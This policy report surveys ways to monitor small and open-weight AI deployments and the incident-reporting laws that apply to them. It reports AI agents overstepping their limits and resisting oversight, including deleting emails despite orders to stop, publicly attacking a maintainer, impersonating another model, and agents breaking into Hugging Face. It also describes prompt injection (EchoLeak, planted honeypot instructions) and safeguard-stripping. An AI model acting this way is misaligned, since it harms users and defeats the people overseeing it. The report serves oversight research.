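An agent needs tools to do anything beyond writing text. Many developers now build these tools to a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers one or more tools, such as a calendar or a web browser, to any compatible agent. Developers publish many of these servers openly, so outsiders can count them.

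Stein, who works at AISI, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 servers published up to February 2026. A language model sorted them into tools for reading information, tools for reasoning about it and tools for acting, such as sending an email or editing a file. Experts who checked samples agreed with the model 81% of the time.

Tools for acting made up 36% of the collection but 65% of downloads. Their share of downloads had been 27% in November 2024, though *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the same study, gives 24%. Most of the growth came from tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. The number of servers with payment tools rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Many of them are for cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer can be impossible to reverse.

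The method can give regulators early notice. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. British financial authorities took part in a trial that used the data to track agents that can make payments.

However, downloads are a weak measure of use. Stein could find download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth. Downloads count installations, so the figures may repeatedly count a programmer who sets up a new virtual computer every morning and miss a company that keeps a private copy of the tool. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out.

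A bigger problem for studying the tail is that the data don't identify the model. A frontier model in a data centre and an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop can use the same payment tool. The study is good evidence that agents in general are gaining the means to act, but it can't show whether that includes agents running on small models.

Employers can use the same standard to find agents that staff have installed without permission. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that popular agents list their MCP servers in files in the user's profile. Searching its computers for these files lets an employer find the agents even when they aren't running. This reveals private use that no outsider could detect, but only on machines the employer controls.

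### Scanning the internet for model servers

Many people who run open-weight models on their own hardware use a free program called Ollama. By default, only the computer it runs on can reach it. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and some owners do this without adding a password.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, searched for such machines with Censys, a company that scans the internet. They found 175,108 of them in 130 countries over 293 days, according to *Silent Brothers*. A little over 30% were in China (The Hacker News, 2026).

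The results are unusually informative about small and compressed models. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 26% of the machines. Of the compression formats SentinelLABS saw, 72% were 4-bit, and one format, Q4_K_M, was on 48% of machines. That is mildly reassuring, because Q4_K_M was the 4-bit format that hardly changed refusals in Kadadekar's tests. But Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2 were the three most common model families by every count SentinelLABS used, so a flaw in one of them could affect many otherwise unrelated machines.

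SentinelLABS saw 36% of the 175,108 machines only once, while 13% accounted for about three-quarters of all sightings. Such scans usually tell machines apart by address, and home internet connections often change address. If this scan used addresses, it counted some machines more than once. The number online at any moment was certainly much lower than the total. About 5,000 machines were both capable and dependable, with an average uptime of 87%.

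A newer, higher figure comes from security researchers at Cyera, who warned in May 2026 that a flaw in Ollama put more than 300,000 exposed installations at risk of data theft, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026). The number of exposed machines may well have grown, but comparing the two figures doesn't show by how much, because one is a running total over almost ten months and the other may be a count at a single time.

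Scans mainly show that a model is present. Nearly half of the machines reported that they supported tools, but their owners may not have connected any. At least 201 had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. That is only about 0.1% of the total, but SentinelLABS could count only instructions that were visible from outside. According to a report carried by LexisNexis, the researchers could read the instructions of roughly a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm. That category is much broader than instructions to ignore safeguards, and the figure doesn't show what anyone did with the models.

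A scanner can learn more about an exposed model by sending it a question. In an earlier scan, reported in *Ollama Drama*, Censys sent two questions to each of about 10,600 public machines, and 1,500 (14%) answered at least one. A simple count of exposed servers therefore overstates how many are usable. Sending questions also uses somebody else's computer without permission, and it raises a privacy problem. In one of its two questions, Censys asked the model to repeat its instructions, which may contain confidential business information.

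Finding a machine doesn't always reveal who owns it. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the network behind nearly a fifth of the machines. It notes that a cloud company can shut down a customer's server, but often nobody has that power over a computer in someone's home.

A scan also finds only servers that their owners have left open, so it will miss the insurer's server if the engineers have secured it properly. Scans therefore overrepresent careless owners, and nobody knows how many closed servers there are for each open one.

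### Collecting cases from social media

People often post screenshots when an AI agent does something alarming. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected such posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026 for *Scheming in the wild*. They looked for "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its user or developer doesn't share, and for related behaviour such as ignoring an order to stop.

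The researchers searched for posts that combined words about AI with words about deception, loss of control or shock, and found 3.39 million that contained an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model cut these to 183,420. A stronger model then read each remaining post, including the text in any screenshot, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. After duplicates were removed, 698 incidents scored 5 or more. On 52 test posts, the stronger model agreed with two experts' joint verdict slightly better than the experts had agreed with each other.

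In one case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of its user's emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop. In the highest-scoring case, which scored 8, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer by name after he rejected its contribution to a widely used programming library. Most cases are less clear, and 74% scored exactly 5. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish an agent with its own aims from one that is bad at following instructions, though the difference may not matter much to someone who has lost their files.

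The examples in the report mostly involve Claude, Gemini, Grok and OpenAI's models. One exception is an agent running on Kimi, a Chinese model, that pretended to be Claude Opus for seven hours. Several other examples name only OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, so the underlying model is unknown. The researchers used software to record the model named in each post, but published no totals by model.

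The shortage of small models probably reflects who posts on X. The search words don't explain it, because they included Llama, Qwen, Mistral and gpt-oss. X users who write about AI are often technology workers, and many of them use programming agents from the big companies. They can see what the agent did, step by step, and take a screenshot. A child with a talking toy bear has no X account, a customer who gets a wrong letter from an insurer has no conversation to screenshot, and the insurer's employee who does have one probably isn't allowed to share it.

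The number of incidents rose nearly fivefold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts reporting suspicious AI behaviour rose only 1.7-fold. Several new agents came out during those months, so more use, riskier models and better-documented complaints could all have contributed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method can't separate these causes.

The project now runs as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from AISI, and it recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double June's total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). July's total was about the same as in the month to 12 March. If the counting rules stayed the same, the monthly total must have fallen by about half in the spring before it recovered.

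The method does find cases that other records miss. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their cases. Few newspapers would cover, for example, the OpenClaw agent that quietly moved another gym member off a waiting list to get its user into a morning class.

### Decoys for attacking agents

People who use AI to commit crimes don't post screenshots, but their agents have to contact the computers they attack. A honeypot is a decoy server that looks worth breaking into but has no real users. Its owner can record each command and treat almost every visitor as suspicious, because nobody has a good reason to log in.

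The difficult part is telling an AI agent from a human attacker or an ordinary attack program. One possible way is to hide an instruction in the decoy's files for any AI reading them to run an unusual command. An ordinary program would ignore the instruction and a person would probably be suspicious, but an agent might follow it.

Decoys can detect attacks by a modified model running on private hardware, where no developer or hosting company can observe it. Any decoy that the University of Toronto's experimental worm tried to infect would have detected it, even though the worm ran on an open-weight model. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that knowledge of how attacking agents behave is currently "almost entirely lacking". They want governments and charities to fund decoys designed for agents, and the operators of existing decoys to start collecting data on agents.

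They also expect agents to vary their methods between attacks, so a pattern learned from one decoy may soon stop working. A decoy would usually record what an agent did but not which model was behind it. It would also miss attackers who choose their targets carefully, and crimes that don't involve breaking into anything, such as voice-cloning scams.

Real targets can sometimes provide the same kind of evidence. In June 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team documented Russian malware called LAMEHUG, which queried a language model for new commands during an attack. The team discovered this by studying an attack on its own country, without access to any AI company's logs.

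### Buying the product and trying it

Anyone can buy an AI toy and test it, as PIRG did when it asked a talking bear about knives. Testers need no help from the toymaker or the model's developer, and the method works for models of any size. Each toy in PIRG's 2025 tests cost less than $200, so staff time was probably the larger expense.

An app-store sweep applies the same idea to software. Testers search a store for a phrase such as "AI friend", install all the apps they find and ask each one the same questions. Brewster and colleagues did something similar with their 25 chatbots.

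Testers can also check whether an app's model runs on the phone by switching off the internet connection. If the drawing app still produces pictures, the model must be on the phone, and a specialist may be able to extract the file and compare its parameters with those of known models. If the app stops working, the model is probably on a server, and the testers still have to guess which model it is from its output.

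The results describe the product as it was on the day of the test, and a company can change the model or its instructions overnight without touching the toy or the app. A few hours of questions will also miss rare failures and harms that build up slowly. Many products aren't sold to the public at all. The software firm that rents out a letter-writing service, for example, may deal only with insurers and can refuse a customer who wants to publish the results.

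### What each method can see

The costs below are rough estimates based on the work involved.

| Method | Small models | Modified open-weight models | Products with AI | What it shows | Cost | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting agent tools | cannot tell | cannot tell | agents only | installations | low | low |
| Searching an employer's computers | on its own machines | on its own machines | agents only | presence | low | high for staff |
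| Internet scans | on open servers | on open servers | rarely | mostly presence | medium | medium |
| Posts on X | rarely | rarely | mostly famous ones | behaviour | low to medium | medium |
| Decoys | if they attack | if they attack | rarely | behaviour | medium | low |
| Purchase tests and app sweeps | inside a product | inside a product | yes | behaviour | under $200 a toy, plus staff | low |

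Analysing the 183,420 screened posts would cost about $3,700 in computing, assuming 4,000 tokens per post and $5 per million tokens. Computing is not the main cost of collecting posts, which also requires paying for access to them and for people to check the results. The privacy risk is medium because a screenshot can contain other people's messages. Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames and used only language models whose providers don't keep the text for training.

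Researchers can make up for some of these weaknesses by combining methods. A scan shows which model files are common on open servers, and most of those files are available to download. Researchers can then test them on their own computers, which gives evidence of how the models behave without sending questions to strangers' machines. They still won't know what instructions the owners have added or what people ask.

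The choice of sample matters too, because searching for famous names is a poor way to find little-known products. A tester who takes every tenth result from an app store will learn more about these products than one who tests the ten most popular apps, although the popular apps may well do more harm in total.

### Systems that nobody outside can see

None of these methods works on a model that runs offline or on a closed private network, unless it attacks someone or comes inside a product that testers can buy. They can't observe the insurer's model, for example, because it uses no public tools, its server is closed to the internet, the insurer's staff don't post about it and no shop sells it. The phone app is only partly visible, because testers can find out which pictures it can draw but not which ones its users ask for.

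When the developer cannot observe a system in use, only the people who run it and those who receive its output can. The operator can keep logs, and recipients may notice that something is wrong. The insurer has the model's drafts, the employees' corrections and the customers' complaints, and could compare all three in an afternoon. A fraudster who runs the same model on a laptop has an equally complete record but will probably delete it.

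## What must be reported by law for systems below the thresholds?

In the EU, the duties for systems of this size depend on what people use them for. If the insurer found that its model's letters had wrongly turned down 200 storm-damage claims, no law written specifically for AI would require it to tell anyone. But from December 2027, a recruitment agency in the EU that fine-tunes the same 8-billion-parameter model to screen job applicants will have to monitor the tool and report serious incidents, even though the two models took almost the same amount of compute to train.

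### Monitoring and reporting for high-risk uses

The AI Act applies these duties to "high-risk" systems, which it defines in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review summarises. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of one, and if that law requires an independent body to check the product before sale.

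Many systems that can cause harm fit neither definition. For insurance, Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so letters about storm damage fall outside it. Annex III generally doesn't cover companion apps either, so if a teenager died after months of conversation with one, its maker would probably not have to file a report under the high-risk rules.

*Article 72* of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to carry out post-market monitoring, which means "actively and systematically" collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Some of the data may come from deployers. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't say how to analyse the data. The Act originally required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans,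 but since an amendment in July 2026, the Commission only has to issue guidance with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident happened. Some reports go instead to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body. Under Article 26, a deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell both the provider and the authority.

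A provider must report an incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if somebody died. The limit is two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The first report may be incomplete.

The provider must then investigate and correct the problem. Until it has told the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is valuable for a fine-tuned model because the company that runs it may have the only copy.

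### Which incidents are serious

The Act recognises four kinds of serious incident:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Harm can count even if the system causes it indirectly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that misreads a medical image, leading a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Harm that results from a user's unexpected mistake would not count.

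The draft interprets harm to health broadly, to include a stay in hospital or a serious psychological illness. It is much stricter about rights, which must be significantly interfered with "on a large scale", and it doesn't say how many people that means. The Commission says authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. Infrastructure failures must be irreversible, such as the permanent loss of patient records. An AI fault that cut off a city's electricity for a day might not qualify unless it also injured someone or destroyed equipment.

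A near miss doesn't count under any of the four headings, since the incident must have led to harm. If the recruitment agency discovered a bias in its tool before using it on real applicants, it would not have to report the bias.

Most of what authorities learn may never become public. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody is required to combine or publish the incident reports. National authorities must forward each report to the Commission and, if the incident concerns fundamental rights, inform the bodies that protect those rights. The public is more likely to hear about a later measure, such as a recall. When the AI Office finds that a system under its supervision broke the rules, it must name the companies in its published decision.

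### A duty with nothing to apply to yet

Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until those rules apply, the reporting duty covers no systems. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore says the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

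If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A recruitment tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could still be on the market in 2032 without a monitoring plan. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Many of these exemptions will end sooner because developers update most AI products often, although companies and regulators may disagree about whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change.

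The maximum fine for failing to report is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. For small and medium-sized companies, the Act sets the maximum at the lower figure, so a toymaker with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

The phone app that draws pictures is not high-risk, but a new ban has applied to it since 2 December 2026. The amendment prohibits companies from selling AI systems intended to make sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It also covers systems that can foreseeably produce such images, if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this and to correct misuse that it observes or is told about. For a provider that still controls its system, such as one running a website, these measures could include ways to track and report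 misuse. The ban gives the app's maker a good reason to listen to complaints, but does not require it to send incident reports to a regulator.

### When the most powerful models cause an incident

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which already applies. They must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The duty applies regardless of how customers use the model, but it does not extend to deployers. The Commission has published a reporting form and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

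OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is an early test of the definition of a serious incident. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, but the Office considered the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report it. Nobody was hurt, and the attack did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously damage property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

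Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A company could argue that the law allowed it to stay silent about a similar break-in.

That argument would have been unnecessary if the attacking agents had run on a small open-weight model, because Article 55 would not have applied to the model and Annex III does not list hacking among its uses. Hugging Face might still have had to report a breach under data-protection law if the attackers had taken personal data, but nobody would have had to report what the AI did.

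### Three state laws for frontier developers

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the beginning of 2027 and allow 72 hours for reporting.

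Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find that all three laws define a critical safety incident identically. There are four kinds:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
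- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The last kind is the only one that doesn't require harm, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face break-in meets every part of that definition. It is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI, and even harder to show that the incident materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. California officials said that the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026).

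These laws don't cover small systems, for two reasons. Their developers are not frontier developers, and the systems rarely cause the kinds of harm the laws list. Removing the compute threshold would therefore achieve little by itself. If a talking toy bear built on a frontier model persuaded one child to drink bleach, the model's developer would almost certainly not have to report it in California. The developer would not have lost control of the model in the usual sense, and one poisoning is far below the law's definition of a catastrophe.

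Arnold and Llerena say the laws also require little in a report beyond the date and a brief summary. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public-records law, although the Office of Emergency Services must prepare an anonymised summary for the governor and legislature every year from 2027. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the office, but only the same four kinds.

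Another Californian law, SB 243, does cover small systems. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators of companion chatbots to report every year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to a crisis service. A state office will publish the data. The law has no compute threshold, so it applies to companion apps however small their models are. The figures would give researchers a partial measure of exposure for small products, which Mengesha and colleagues lacked, but they will not show how often a chatbot encouraged self-harm.

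US federal law does not clearly require such incidents to be reported, according to Fischer and Presta. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it assigned a senior defence official to design a process. Three federal agencies published guidance the next day, but it was voluntary, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox.

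### Security reports for connected products

The talking bear already falls under a different EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or a network, and specifically mentions internet-connected toys that talk. Under its timetable, manufacturers' duty to report began on 11 September 2026, 15 months before most of the Act's other requirements. The duty also covers products that were already on sale.

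A manufacturer must report when it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, more details within 72 hours and a final report later. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform the affected users.

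If hackers stole recordings of children from the toymaker's servers, the toymaker would probably have to report it within a day. It would not have to report that the bear had told a child where to find the knives, because nobody had attacked the bear and its security had not failed. Some AI faults are harder to classify. A hidden phrase that made a commercial AI app reveal private messages could reasonably count as a vulnerability, which the manufacturer would have to report once it knew that attackers were using the phrase.

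### China and South Korea

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counted only China and the EU as having mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Mengesha and colleagues' May 2026 list leaves China out. The difference may depend on whether China's rules, which mostly concern unlawful content and cybersecurity, count as reporting AI incidents.

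China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, have no compute threshold. A provider that discovers illegal content in its service's output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also report users it catches using the service for illegal activities. In principle, these duties apply equally to a small company's chatbot and a famous one. But the measures cover only services for the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Illegal content also includes political speech that the government forbids, so the reports serve censorship as well as safety.

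South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, combines a compute threshold with a list of "high-impact" uses that includes hiring. Developers of systems above the threshold must have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, while companies with high-impact systems must manage risks, provide human oversight and keep records. Mengesha and colleagues did not count South Korea among the jurisdictions that require companies to report AI incidents.

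### A toy, a hiring tool and a fraudster's model

The table applies the EU's rules and the three state laws for frontier developers to three made-up cases. In two of the cases, the outcome depends on the details.

| Case | Who must report in the EU? | Who must report under the state frontier laws? | Would the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toy gives dangerous advice, but the child is unhurt | nobody | nobody | only from parents, testers or journalists |
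| The child follows the advice and is badly hurt | probably the toymaker, and possibly the model's developer | nobody | perhaps, if there is a recall |
| A hiring tool rejects applicants because of their sex or ethnicity | the tool's provider, from December 2027, if the scale is large | nobody | probably not from the report |
| A hiring tool wrongly rejects applicants at random | nobody | nobody | probably not |
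| A fraudster uses a hobbyist's modified model | nobody | nobody | perhaps about the fraud, rarely about the model |

The toymaker's duty to report comes mainly from older law. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires a manufacturer to notify the authorities when its product causes an accident that seriously harms someone's health. This rule already applies, whatever model is inside the toy, though the toymaker could deny that a conversation caused the accident.

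The AI Act probably adds no reporting duty for most talking toys. Under the 2026 amendment, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Being inside a regulated product isn't enough. A toy bear's chatbot is meant to entertain, so a separate filter that blocks its dangerous answers is more likely to count as a safety component than the chatbot itself. Even if a regulator classified the toy as high-risk, the reporting duty would not start until August 2028, and a design already on sale before then could stay exempt.

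If the bear's language model carries systemic risk, its developer might have to report a serious injury under Article 55, but only if the developer finds out about it. If the bear contains a small open-weight model, the model's developer would not have to report the injury.

The hiring tool is the clearest example of an EU reporting duty that applies to a small model. The recruitment agency that fine-tuned the model is the tool's provider, and the developer of the original model has no duty to report the incident. The Commission's draft guidance lists a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender as an example of a reportable breach. If the agency's tool discriminated in the same way in at least three EU countries, this could be a widespread infringement, and the agency would have two days to report it instead of 15.

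Someone has to notice a problem before it can be reported, and a single employer may not have enough data to do so. Suppose that 100 equally qualified men and 100 equally qualified women apply to one employer, and its AI hiring tool accepts 30 of the men and 20 of the women. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the employer might reasonably dismiss it. If 20 employers had the same results, an agency that combined them would find that the tool had accepted 600 of 2,000 men and 400 of 2,000 women, a gap that chance could not plausibly explain. This is a strong argument for giving the monitoring duty to the provider, which can collect results from all its customers.

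If quantization instead made the tool misread some CVs at random and reject good candidates of every background, there might be no breach of fundamental rights to report, though the people affected could lose just as much. From December 2027, employers will have to tell applicants when they use such tools, so a rejected candidate will at least have a reason to suspect the software.

In the fraud case, a hobbyist removes an open-weight model's safeguards and shares the result for free. A stranger then uses it to write convincing messages from a fake bank. The hobbyist used too little computing power to count as the modified model's provider under the Commission's rule of thumb, and the AI Act exempts most free and open-source systems that are not high-risk. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover software shared without any commercial purpose. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the website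 that hosts the model to alert the police if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but ordinary fraud doesn't meet that test.

The fraudster will not report their own crime. Banks in the EU send regulators statistics on payment fraud, which will include the victims' losses if the banks learn of them. Those statistics cover payment methods and amounts, and a bank cannot tell which model wrote the message.

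## What monitoring has been proposed below the thresholds, and what speaks against it?

Compute thresholds place duties on whoever trained a very large model. Several proposals would instead base duties on what a system can do once it is in use, or place them on other companies in the supply chain, such as the websites that distribute modified copies of models. Most of these proposals have not been implemented, so much of the evidence about them comes from other industries and from the websites' own attempts to enforce their rules.

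### What a system may do by itself

Matias and Zhang, responding to New York's RAISE Act, argue that compute thresholds can't account for AI agents. They want regulators to judge risk by how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

The insurer's model now drafts letters that an employee sends. If the insurer connected the model to its payment system and let it settle small claims on its own, the model would have more autonomy and more tools, but its training compute would still be about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. By these criteria, it would then need closer attention than a much larger model that only summarises documents. The talking bear has little autonomy and few tools, but it could qualify for closer attention on setting alone because its users are small children.

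The criteria are harder to apply than a compute threshold, because autonomy has no agreed unit and an engineer can give an agent a new tool in an afternoon. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether the system can spend money without a person's approval. Setting is easier to define, and the EU has already tried to do so with its list of high-risk uses, although the list leaves out the storm-damage letters and most companion apps.

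Small firms, which the compute thresholds exempt, could also face new costs. A test based on tools could cover a two-person business whose agent books appointments and takes deposits. One answer is to give such a business very light duties, such as saving its logs and reporting serious failures, without requiring it to publish a safety plan.

### Duties for whoever modifies a model

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compare three ways to deal with the risks of modification. Lawmakers could regulate downstream developers directly, make the original developers responsible for foreseeable modifications, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law.

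Regulating downstream developers directly would let an authority act against a person who strips a model's safeguards. But these developers are numerous and varied. Microsoft's service that lets customers build on OpenAI's models and modify them grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs would be hardest for the smallest firms to bear, and some would stop development or ignore the rules. Downstream developers may also know too little about the original model to judge how their changes have affected it.

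Original developers are fewer and usually richer than those who modify their models. They could test how a model behaves after typical modifications, screen customers, limit fine-tuning or leave a margin for error in their safety assessments. Much of this is impractical for an open-weight model, because its developer can't screen people who download a copy from someone else. Williams and colleagues worry that developers of closed models would store customers' conversations for long periods or forbid modifications. If rules covered only original developers, a company could evade them by setting up a subsidiary to do the forbidden fine-tuning.

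Guidance costs little and needs no new law, but many small developers would never read it. Liability law has the advantage of applying only to harm that has happened. But the customer who paid for her own roof would have to prove that the insurer was careless with a model she has never seen.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, regulating the original developers, and watching for harm from modified models before placing duties on the people who modify them. They found verifiable cases of such harm "surprisingly scarce", and suspect that this is partly because journalists rarely look into whether someone had modified the model. Incident databases seldom record this either, so waiting for evidence is a weak plan on its own. A simple duty to register modified models would help produce that evidence, an advantage that Williams and colleagues list for light obligations.

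If direct regulation does become necessary, they suggest a test with three questions:

- Is the original model already regulated?
- Did the modifier knowingly or intentionally change its safeguards in a significant way?
- Does the modifier have another reason to think the change could create unacceptable risks, such as a warning from the original developer?

The duties would apply if the answer is yes to the first question and to at least one of the others. The modifier would have to register with an authority, explain what they changed and how they intend to use the result, and show that the risk is acceptable.

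A hobbyist who deliberately strips the safeguards from a regulated model would meet this test. The insurer probably would not, because it unknowingly weakened its model's refusals. If the law regulated only frontier models, nobody who modified an 8-billion-parameter model would have any duties. The proposal would mostly stop people from undoing the oversight of powerful models, and would add little oversight of models that never had it.

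It could also burden open research. A student who removes a model's refusals to learn how they work would have to register and justify the project, because the student has deliberately changed the model's safeguards. Williams and colleagues would let modifiers satisfy the second duty by confining the model to a restricted environment, which many academic projects could do easily. A student who wanted to publish the modified model for others to check would find that duty harder to meet.

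### Reports from the whole supply chain

Developers of open-weight models can't observe most incidents, so Matias and Zhang want reporting from every company in the chain that puts a model into use. For the letter-writing service, these could include the hosting company, the software firm and the insurer, each of which has information the others lack.

A country could start with a single industry. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, propose adding AI incidents to India's telecommunications rules. India has no general AI law, and its existing rules cover hacking and data breaches but not a spam filter that blocks legitimate messages or a network program that gives some customers consistently worse service. Agarwal and Nene want operators to report high-risk AI failures to an existing government body. They consider the EU's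 standard of "serious and irreversible" disruption too high for this industry because it would exclude a gradual decline in service.

Agarwal and Nene define an incident very broadly, including any AI event that introduces bias or unpredictable outcomes. India has more than a billion phone subscribers, and a spam filter operating at that scale must block some legitimate messages every day. If operators reported each one, officials would have too many trivial cases to review. Agarwal and Nene limit mandatory reporting to high-risk failures, which should exclude most of these cases. Operators could report the rest as monthly totals, such as the number of messages the filter blocked and the number it later released. Totals take little time to read, and they include the amount of use, which individual incident reports lack.

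A report is also little use if it leaves out the cause. Ezell and colleagues say companies should include some information in every report about an AI agent and keep other information in case investigators ask for it.

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | relevant parts of the logs, with personal details removed | complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it |
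| System | exact version of the model and product, and its settings | records of training and later changes, and a secure way to examine the model |
| Tools | name and version of each tool, and what the agent could do with it | what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, and how the agent got access |

EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers discovered in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates why outsiders need logs to investigate some AI failures. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public accounts don't explain why the assistant complied. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or recognized the text as malicious and followed it anyway. Those faults need different repairs, and an outsider couldn't tell which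 one occurred without the logs.

The exact model version would be the most useful entry for monitoring small, widely deployed systems, because it would let a regulator connect failures in products that run the same version under different names. But companies that rent a modified model may not know which version they are using.

Complete logs contain people's private conversations, so Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them for a limited time, and longer for riskier tasks such as helping users with financial decisions. They note that Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Under such limits, a customer who learned a year later that a letter misstated her insurance policy could find that the log had been deleted.

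Even a complete log can be misleading. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that there is no reliable way to prevent this. Ezell and colleagues caution that an agent's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its decision. Investigators would do better to rely on records of what the agent did, such as the payments it made.

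Companies also have reasons not to report. Matias and Zhang think New York's law encourages some of them to avoid it. They want systems that make reporting cheaper, common standards for reports, and strict rules on investigators' conflicts of interest. R Street, a US think tank, suggests a voluntary alternative in which the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, would build channels for sharing information about AI agents. Companies would probably find this easier to accept, but the least careful ones could choose not to take part.

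### Measuring use without reading conversations

Reports of harm are hard to interpret without usage figures. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments link data on which products contain which models, how people use those products, and what harm results. Officials might learn, for example, that employers in many industries screen CVs with the same few systems. A bias in one of these systems could shut an applicant out of many jobs at once.

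Stein and colleagues list figures that governments could request, including the number of users, the amount of computing each industry uses, the purposes of requests and how often products use tools. They point to payment companies, which already send combined data to the UK's Office for National Statistics. A 2017 law lets that office require businesses to answer its surveys. This is an advantage because the companies that answer a voluntary survey may be the ones with the least to hide.

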